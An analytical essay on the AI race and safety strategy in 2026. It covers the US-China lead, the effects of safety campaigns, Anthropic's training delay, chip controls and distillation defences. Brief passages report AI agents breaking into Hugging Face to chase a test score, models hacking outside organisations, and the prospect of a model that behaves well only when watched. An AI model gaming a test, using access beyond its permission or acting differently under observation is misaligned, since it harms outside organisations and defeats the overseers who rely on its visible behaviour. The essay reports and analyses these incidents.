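AI companies have so far struggled to stay far ahead. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published it in 2017 and was then overtaken by OpenAI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals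 too.

Copying takes time, however. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. Academics needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Epoch AI adds that the leaders also learn from the companies behind them by reading their papers and studying their open models.

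A company also can't take the lead by copying. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because, as Chinese media paraphrased him, distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to surpass the leader. To overtake, a company needs more chips than its rivals or an innovation they lack.

AI that does AI research could widen the gap. The leader can use its best model for its own research before anyone outside has seen it, and can run more copies because it has more chips. Suppose this lets the leader make two months of ordinary progress every month, while a follower with weaker models makes one and a half. After a year, the leader has gained another six months of ordinary progress without either side buying more chips. Even if the follower stays seven months behind, faster progress makes the difference in capability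 larger. Seven months of progress adds about 8 points on Epoch AI's index at the usual rate and 24 points at three times that rate.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would lock in a lead. Self-improvement runs away only if each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to find, and technologies usually show diminishing returns. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottlenecks, and think competitors might have an advantage there. Electricity looks like the weakest part of that argument. China generates about twice as much as the United States but lacks advanced chips, and Qian explains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power is no use for training AI without advanced chips and memory.

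Theft could undo a lead faster than any of this. Followers can't distil a model that a company keeps to itself, but a spy who copies the model's files gets all of its abilities at once. Arbel and Tokson think AI companies' defences are often inadequate against skilled state hackers. A thief with few chips would still struggle to do research with the stolen model on the same scale as its owner.

### What forecasters expect

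Most forecasts favour the United States over the next few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when AI may begin to improve itself rapidly. It expects China to be three to six months behind then, because Chinese chips will still be expensive to make and less advanced. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was much less sure about what happens later. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reaches a similar view on hardware, finding that China has made real progress in chips but still faces major bottlenecks.

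Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI after tightening export controls and disrupting distillation. In the other, the two countries are nearly level. Anthropic would profit from both measures, so its claims about how much they matter deserve some caution.

At least one forecast that China would catch up early has failed. In May 2025 Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. By mid-December no Chinese model had passed o3, which came out in April, on Epoch AI's index. None of these forecasts includes odds for individual companies.

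### From months to chances

With a bell curve for the difference in finishing dates, as before, the chance that a Chinese project finishes ahead of every American one is:

| Expected American lead | Standard deviation of 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9% | 25% | 37% |
| 7 months | 1% | 12% | 28% |
| 9 months | under 1% | 7% | 23% |

The 12-month column probably overstates China's chances, since it implies larger swings than any Epoch AI recorded between 2023 and 2025. The three-month column seems to understate the uncertainty, because the gap shrank from 14 months to four over the same period. The middle column is a reasonable compromise, and a range of 1 to 25% with a best guess near 10% fits the evidence. A follower that depends on copying is less likely to overtake the leader than the bell curve implies, but a theft or an unexpected discovery could cause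 a bigger upset than the curve allows.

The American companies are much harder to separate. Imagine that one is expected to finish three months before two evenly matched rivals, and that the difference between any two has a standard deviation of six months. The leader would then finish first among the three about 55% of the time, and each rival about 23%. If all three were level, each would have a one-in-three chance. China has about a 10% chance of being first, and Meta, SpaceXAI and newcomers together have a small chance. That leaves the leading company with perhaps a 30 to 50% chance and each of the next two with 15 to 30%. Anthropic is the most plausible leader today, but the past year gives little reason to expect it to stay ahead.

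These chances determine whom to persuade. If one company were 90% likely to finish first and the runner-up 5%, the runner-up's danger would have to fall 18 times as much as the leader's to reduce total risk equally. With chances of 45% and 20%, it would have to fall only a little more than twice as much, which is plausible if the runner-up has neglected safety and the leader has already taken the easy measures. If the companies are equally likely to finish first, the best one to persuade is the one whose danger would fall most for the same money. Someone who can't tell which company will win can also look for safety measures that all three would adopt.

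A rival's chance of being first limits how much slowing it can reduce risk. Suppose again that an American winner would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.2 and a Chinese winner with probability 0.4. Even stopping every Chinese project would reduce total risk by only 0.002 if China's chance of being first is 1%, compared with 0.024 at 12% and 0.05 at 25%. Lowering the danger from 0.20 to 0.15 at a single American company with a 40% chance of winning would reduce total risk by 0.02.

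A short delay achieves only part of this. If the expected American lead is seven months, with a standard deviation of six, one extra month of delay lowers China's chance by about three percentage points and total risk by 0.006. The same delay lowers total risk by about 0.010 if the expected lead is only four months, and by about 0.001 if the lead is seven months but the standard deviation is three. Slowing Chinese projects therefore looks most useful to someone who thinks they are close behind and clearly more dangerous, and nearly useless to someone who thinks the American lead is safe.

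All this assumes that only the first success matters. 80,000 Hours advises readers to expect that whatever worries them about the best American models will appear in Chinese models about six months later. Unless the first project to succeed can prevent that, making a careless Chinese project safer is worth much more than its chance of succeeding first suggests.

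## What does raising safety concern achieve?

A warning about AI improves safety only if someone acts on it. The person who hears it has to believe it, have the authority to act, change the company's priorities, and commit staff or computing power. The resulting work then has to make the AI less dangerous. A campaign can fail at any of these steps.

### From a warning to a safer system

Suppose a campaign tries to persuade one senior executive. The chances below are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

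| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign persuades the executive | 30% | 30% |
| The executive has authority over the decision | 50% | 15% |
| The executive changes the company's priorities | 50% | 7.5% |
| The company commits staff or computing power | 60% | 4.5% |
| The work makes the AI less dangerous | 50% | 2.25% |

The campaign has only about a 2% chance of success, even though no single step looks hopeless. If every step had an 80% chance, the campaign would still succeed only a third of the time.

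In the earlier example, making one leading American company safer lowered total risk by 0.02. With a 2.25% chance of achieving that, the campaign lowers total risk by 0.00045 on average. An extra month of delay to Chinese projects lowered total risk by 0.006 in the middle case, so a campaign for that delay would need a 7.5% chance of success to do equally well.

The choice of person can matter more than the quality of the argument. Raising the chance of persuasion from 30% to 40% lifts the overall chance to 3%, while picking an executive who certainly controls the decision lifts it to 4.5%.

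Some executives are already worried about AI's risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on them to 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic. Competition usually keeps such people from slowing down. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. Someone who accepts those numbers and expects other companies to continue will not stop alone, however worried they are.

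### A few executives or many researchers?

One view is that a campaign should first identify the decision it wants, such as keeping a discovery secret or postponing a release, and then find the few people who control it. Raising general worry among junior staff is a slow and unreliable way to reach those people. It also leaves the newly worried staff with nothing specific to do.

One reason to talk to many researchers is that nobody knows in advance which decisions will matter. The crucial one may come up inside a company, at short notice, when outsiders can't help. An engineer who sees something odd in a training run has to recognise that it is alarming and feel able to report it. Senior people are also harder to reach and more wary, because so many others want something from them.

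Persuading a company and persuading individual researchers can move similar numbers of people to safety work. In the table, the company has a 4.5% chance of committing resources. If that means moving 100 employees to safety work, the campaign moves 4.5 people on average. Suppose the same money would reach 50 researchers, of whom 30% become worried and a fifth of those switch to safety work. That moves three people, with much less risk of achieving nothing.

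Researchers can also change what executives do. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Influencing executives is harder in a large company, where staff are promoted for visible achievements such as launches. If a model has to pass a safety test before release, for example, staff have a reason to build models that pass without being safer.

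*Ways to buy time* warns that badly prepared conversations may confuse researchers as well as alienate them. It quotes a critic who thinks this has already happened. The critic says that advocates squeezed their arguments into the form of machine-learning papers, and that some readers concluded ordinary training methods had nearly solved the problem. Another commenter thought that half of the proposed projects would do harm if done poorly, and that safety teams inside the companies were better placed to do the other half.

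Many people who could raise AI developers' safety concern are joining the companies. Hashim reported in June that economists and philosophers were leaving universities for AI companies, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor. These academics may have more influence inside the companies, but the public loses critics who don't depend on the companies for their pay.

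### How concern spread in 2026

Concern rose sharply in 2026, and most of the turning points were things AI systems did. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This pushed the Trump administration into deciding which models companies could release, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its CEO, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, Axios reports.

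A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies (1,324 by a later count; Willison, 2026) published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause and that the companies wanted to be able to slow down later.

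The signatories' reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to the full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Amodei signed the letter, which makes it hard to read as a staff revolt against managers. The letter is better evidence that concern was already widespread among company leaders than that employees had changed anyone's mind.

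The wider public paid more attention in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Pop singers shared Coxon's post. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls Coxon the tipping point. Within days Amodei published the first essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it.

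Coxon's resignation was not the only cause of public concern about AI. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun points out that many Americans were already angry about data centres in August, when the Hugging Face break-in was still a fairly minor story. That anger then merged with the fear of uncontrolled AI agents. News of more break-ins also kept coming, and KTVU lists disclosures by Anthropic in July, Meta in August and Google in September that their models had hacked outside organisations. If Coxon had resigned a year earlier, the same post might have drawn little notice, so the effect of a resignation depends a great deal on what people have just seen AI do.

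### What the companies changed

Endorsing a slowdown commits a chief executive to little. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched new models or products between late September and 8 October, just after their leaders had agreed that the race should slow. Launches are a poor measure of the pace of research, since a company may have finished the model months before. The computing power, staff and time a company devotes to safety are better measures of its safety effort.

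Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gives a range of 6 to 12%, but the 12% seems to be the share for research that AI itself carries out, which EconoTimes reports separately. Because the week ended one day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the 6% is a useful baseline for judging what Anthropic has promised since. It is close to the 5% that Gan assumes, so Anthropic still has room for the faster learning that Gan expects from a larger share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects such numbers to shift if developers coordinate on a slower pace.

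Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Most of the employees moved first came from teams that make models more capable or run them, so moving them probably also slows Anthropic a little.

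OpenAI's record is more mixed. It promised to admit independent evaluators, and in September it disclosed six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, Scripps News reports. In October it fired three safety researchers in the week that David Robinson resigned, according to thezvi. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given evaluators quite the employee-like access it promised.

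### The six-week delay

Anthropic's best-known step was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, from November to January. It said the delay was to protect the model's files from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic really delayed training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time for later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would expose a fake pause.

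Some better evidence that the delay is real comes from a document Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The document told investors about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic postponed something. The filing also means that Anthropic decided on the delay weeks before announcing it. By then the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and the first essay had all happened, so public concern may have contributed. Amodei says only that no incident at Anthropic prompted the delay. RogerDearnaley suggests another reason, that Chinese companies were falling behind and waiting was less risky for Anthropic.

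The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay is the difference between the dates on which those capabilities arrive with and without the intervention. The forecasters are unsure about many of the model's inputs, so Lifland gives a median.

The estimated loss is small because the postponed run can use whatever Anthropic's other research discovers in the meantime. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks' use of the next model in its own research. If that model would make research 6% faster, a guess chosen to match the estimate, going without it for 42 days would lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. If it would make research 25% faster, the loss would be ten and a half days.

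Anthropic's other new rule may cause a longer delay. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A two-week wait can cause more delay than a six-week one because it applies to every new model, and each wait also slows the research behind the next model.

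These estimates cover only the delay, and Anthropic may have contributed more by moving people into safety work. By the earlier calculation, the delay is worth about two person-years of safety research. A hundred employees working on safety for a year contribute 100 person-years, about fifty times as much. Some of them will work on security rather than alignment, newcomers may be less productive, and Anthropic may hire others to take their old jobs. Even if their work were worth only a tenth as much for these reasons, it would still be worth about five times as much as the delay.

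Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point about temporary slowdowns in early September (Fortune, 2026). He called them a good first step, but said companies also had to use the time to put serious controls in place, which still seemed to be missing.

### What officials did

According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's government was not keen either, dismissing Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

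At the end of September, though, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Amodei says the steps recommended in the Accord are similar to Anthropic's earlier promise to admit independent evaluators.

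The administration had thus refused to slow AI down but accepted oversight within weeks. Auditors require little from the government and leave the companies free to race, so they were probably the easiest measure to agree on. How much they reduce risk depends on what they are allowed to see, what happens when they find a problem, and how competitors respond.

State politicians went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to slow down together until they had made progress on alignment and safety. California's governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who broke the ban, according to Scripps News. Their proposal is still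 only a bill, and for now most of these measures show concern rather than effort.

### When worried people start AI companies

Safety concern has also created competing AI developers. Elon Musk, one of the first famous people to worry about AI, helped fund OpenAI, which was meant to keep a few people or companies from controlling the technology. Amodei and others later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which was built around the fear that AI could end humanity, is now worth $1 trillion and is losing allies who helped build it. If these companies brought dangerous AI even a year closer, that could outweigh a lot of successful persuasion.

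Amodei argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have named a practice, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in it. This works best for a company in the lead, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

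thezvi likes the recruiting method but thinks it has a flaw. Applicants may praise a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would give the other companies a false idea of what recruits want. The bigger objection is that competitors copy Anthropic's speed along with its safety practices, and that even its best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires.

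Nobody can say how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI or Anthropic. Google was already doing much of the basic research, and other founders might have started similar companies a little later. Musk is also only one example. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, responded to the same worries by becoming one of the largest funders of AI safety research. A campaign aimed at very rich people should consider what they are likely to do once they are convinced. Someone who hears that AI is dangerous, but not why it is hard to make safe, may well decide to build it first.

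### The valley of doom

Governments may react in the same way. Some safety advocates think the risk is moderate while officials know little about advanced AI, rises as they come to see it as a source of national power, and falls only when they understand that it could escape anyone's control. They call the middle stage the "valley of doom".

Before the valley, ordinary worries about jobs, children or privacy can produce rules that slow AI down. In the valley, officials think mainly about what happens if China builds superintelligence first, and security arguments tend to override all other concerns. After the Second World War, American and Soviet leaders knew how dangerous nuclear weapons were but failed to agree on international control. Past the valley, officials see that superintelligence would threaten their own country whoever built it, which gives them a reason to seek a treaty.

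Whether to alert officials therefore depends on how likely they are to cross the valley. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% if they remain unaware, 35% if they get stuck in the valley and 10% if they cross it. If their chance of crossing is *q*, alerting them leads to a risk of 0.35 − 0.25*q*, which is below 25% only if *q* is above 40%. If the risk with unaware officials were 15%, *q* would have to be above 80% for alerting them to reduce the risk.

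Trump's remark about winning seems to place him in the valley. Yet Nolan reports that the same administration held back GPT-5.6 over fears about cyberattacks, and that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with the administration's export controls. Officials can evidently want to win the race while also restricting the companies in it. But fear of misuse doesn't get them across the valley, because officials who fear misuse can still want to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible and keep it secret.

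By late 2026 the companies and the news were alerting officials daily, so advocates could hardly leave them unaware. Advocates can still influence what officials take the danger to be. The Hugging Face break-in was useful for this because the attacker was an AI system pursuing a test score, and no foreign government or criminal was behind it. Explaining such incidents to politicians in detail is probably safer than talking generally about how powerful AI will become. Distinguishing ordinary competition over technology from a race to superintelligence also helps, because a politician can then favour the first and oppose the second.

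### Does the effort last?

Safety effort may work like a thermostat. Alarming incidents make people worry, and worried people spend more on safety. Incidents then become rarer, people relax, and spending falls again.

Suppose that without any safety effort there would be ten incidents a year. Each unit of effort prevents one, and companies supply one unit for each incident they still see. Effort then settles at five units, with five incidents a year. If a donor pays for two more units, incidents fall, so the companies cut their own effort to four units. Total effort rises only to six, so half of the donation replaces work that the companies would have paid for.

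Persuasion changes how strongly companies respond to incidents. If they supplied two units of effort per incident instead of one, effort would settle at about 6.7 units and incidents at 3.3. Doubling their concern raises effort by only a third because the extra effort prevents some of the incidents that prompt it. But the gain lasts as long as companies remain equally sensitive to incidents.

Some people conclude that preventing small incidents now may be useless or even harmful, since a frightening one could lead to a treaty. Acting on that conclusion is dangerous because small incidents have real victims, a large one may be impossible to contain, and officials may respond to it by racing harder. The argument is more convincing as advice about what to fund. Donors can fund work that companies have little commercial reason to do and that doesn't hide warning signs, such as research on verifying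 a treaty. They can also fund policy groups that have a plan ready when the next incident happens.

Safety concern responds only to problems that people can see, so a model that behaves well under observation and badly elsewhere would lower concern without being any safer.

It is too early to tell whether safety effort will fall back when incidents stop, because they came almost monthly from July to September 2026. More capable models may keep producing them. If they do stop, voluntary measures will be the easiest to cut. The Accord would not prevent a company from letting its new safety team shrink after an uneventful year, which is one reason Amodei wants Congress to make such safeguards compulsory.

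## What does slowing a rival achieve?

When a rival loses something it needs, the delay lasts only until it finds a substitute. A company that can no longer rent foreign chips may smuggle some in, buy weaker ones at home or train smaller models. These take time or money, so some delay remains, but it is usually shorter than one would expect from the loss. Most of the recent evidence comes from American measures against Chinese projects.

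### Chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers clearly still want them. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Black-market prices had also doubled within a few months, so the same budget bought half as many chips there.

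Smuggling offsets part of the loss. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimates that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Expansión reports that the Institute for Progress assumes 276,000 for 2026, or 4% of what American chipmakers planned to produce. The institute estimates that smuggled chips supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Epoch AI earlier estimated a third or more.

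Nobody has counted these chips, so the national totals depend mostly on the forecasters' assumptions. C4ADS, a nonprofit that searches trade records, found $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through other Asian countries between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That amount would buy well under 1% of the chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 alone.

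Even perfect enforcement would have a limited effect. The Institute for Progress calculates that if no American chips had reached China in 2026, legally or illegally, the United States would have got 31 times as much AI computing power as China. If the overall American advantage rose from its present 16 times to 31 times, it would almost double, which would add about three months to the American lead by the rule in the section on who is likely to succeed first. With an expected lead of seven months, three more would lower total risk by about 0.015, slightly less than making one leading American company safer did in the same example.

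Chinese chips are a slower substitute than smuggled ones. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that all of Huawei's output for the year will have less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia ships worldwide, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026), citing CNAS, reports that only about 26% of the chips Huawei's manufacturer SMIC makes with its 7-nanometre process are usable, against 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Memory chips are also scarce.

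The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That increase would not by itself show independence, because the share would rise even if China made no more chips than today but imported fewer. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, according to Heffernan. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together and using far more electricity.

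It is disputed whether the controls have hastened Chinese chipmaking. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, argues that Washington kept tightening and loosening its rules until Chinese planners concluded they could not rely on American chips. When the United States agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese customs blocked the imports, and by April Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. The blockage supports Jordamøn's argument, but it also means Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage, since it turned away chips its companies could have used at once.

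The United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines, which slows China's efforts to make its own chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is expanding slowly, largely because it struggles to get advanced machines. The controls should therefore keep working for some years, though less well each year. Nvidia has already lost nearly all of its Chinese sales. Once China can do without American chips, the United States will no longer be able to slow it by withholding them.

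### Rented computing power

Chinese companies have got round the limits on buying chips by renting them in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts the share at two-fifths. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which uses a newer model, puts it at a fifth of all computing power and a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced AI.

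A rule the American Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

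ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, the country's large-scale computing power will be a little over a month behind schedule by the end of 2028. Chinese AI would fall behind by less. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's computing power to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, or roughly one doubling every 15 months. A doubling is worth about three and a quarter months of AI progress, so each month's delay in computing power delays AI progress by only about a fifth of a month.

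| Share of rented computing power stopped | Delay in computing power | Delay in AI progress | Total risk saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 months | 0.5 months | 0.003 |
| 50% | 5 months | 1.1 months | 0.007 |
| 75% | 7.5 months | 1.6 months | 0.009 |
| 100% | 10 months | 2.2 months | 0.012 |

The last column again assumes an expected American lead of seven months, with a standard deviation of six, and a Chinese winner twice as dangerous as an American one. The table may understate the delay, because a developer can't easily replace one very large cluster with many small ones. Z.ai's next flagship model is already late, and Lin reports that, according to someone familiar with Moonshot's operations, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power.

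However, national progress depends on the best-supplied company, and the rule hurts some companies much more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If training on Huawei's chips works, the rule may do more to change which Chinese company is ahead than to change when the first one finishes.

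Chinese companies have several ways round the rule. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so they could rent chips there, though ChinaTalk expects the government to close this gap. They can also hide behind intermediaries or move to countries that attract less attention. The rule exempts computing power used only for recommending content, and the two largest Malaysian sites belong to a company that gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The rule could stop a quarter of the rentals or three quarters, depending on how strictly officials read that exemption.

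Some of the costs fall on firms outside the AI race. TSMC and Samsung have paused shipments to Xiaomi and other phone makers while they work out which chips need a licence. Data-centre owners lose large customers. The Commerce Department, which is already slow to handle licence applications, expects about a hundred more a year.

### Stopping distillation

AI companies can make their models harder to copy without waiting for a government to act. They mainly protect the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer, because another model can learn more from that text than from the answer alone.

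In October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extract from Claude by 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Their success rate at recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

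Both companies evaluated their own defences, and both measured how much attackers obtained rather than how much it helped them. Even a 99% cut to the 180 million messages that Chinese companies had collected would leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small model.

Another OpenAI experiment suggests that hiding the reasoning may not be enough. The company trained two copies of one model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries and answers that ordinary users see. The copy that saw the reasoning usually did better early on. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other copy did better with less. OKDiario reports that OpenAI still thinks hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking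 skills.

Distillers can also learn from what a model does. A model that writes software has to show the customer its code and many of its actions, and a distiller can run the code to check whether it works. ChinaTalk adds that researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Some companies buy records of other people's conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can copy it from that developer's model.

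Rivals also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its new defences will hold.

If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation speeds Chinese developers up by 6.5 months, defences that removed half of this benefit would delay them by over three months. That is a longer delay than the rental rule could cause even if it stopped every rental. If Chinese companies gain little from distillation, as the sceptics argue, the defences would hardly delay them.

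Besides delaying a rival, blocking distillation can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a safety benefit that doesn't depend on the race. *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) warns that a copied model may have the original's ability to attack computer systems but lack its safeguards.

The companies and their customers share the cost. Anthropic has given up trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of paid traffic, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. It now charges for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones, and some developers have had to rewrite their software. Anthropic says its filter blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, but a service that receives millions of requests a day could still block thousands of legitimate ones.

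### Guarding models and secrets

Good security keeps a rival from making a sudden jump by stealing a model's *weights*, the numbers that contain everything the model has learned, but it doesn't slow the rival's own work.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that China steals a leading model, and that the theft would leave both countries equally likely to finish first. Security that halved the chance of theft would lower total risk by about 0.008, slightly more than delaying every Chinese project by a month would.

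Chip controls support security, since a stolen model is less useful to a thief with few chips. They also make security more important, because a company that can't buy or rent enough chips has more reason to steal a model, as ChinaTalk points out.

Security has limits, though. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, but rivals can distill a model without them, according to CNAS (2026). Research ideas are also much harder to guard than files because researchers gossip and change employers, as Epoch AI notes. To stop these leaks, a company would have to limit what its employees can see and whom they can talk to, which would slow its own research, including its safety research.

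### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States can go further and threaten to wreck a rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that such threats could keep the peace, as nuclear weapons did in the Cold War, and calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

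Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that sees a rival hurrying to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the first state, so it has a strong reason to disable the project before it is finished. The rival can foresee this, and large data centres are hard to hide or defend, so it should expect to lose its project and has little reason to start it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed.

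Sabotaging a rival would be selective slowing, but if both governments credibly threatened sabotage, the effect would be closer to general slowing, because each would hold back its own most dangerous work.

The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are building. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, doubts that they will always be able to. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can use the threat to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a data centre and report only whether it complies with the rules, without revealing secrets.

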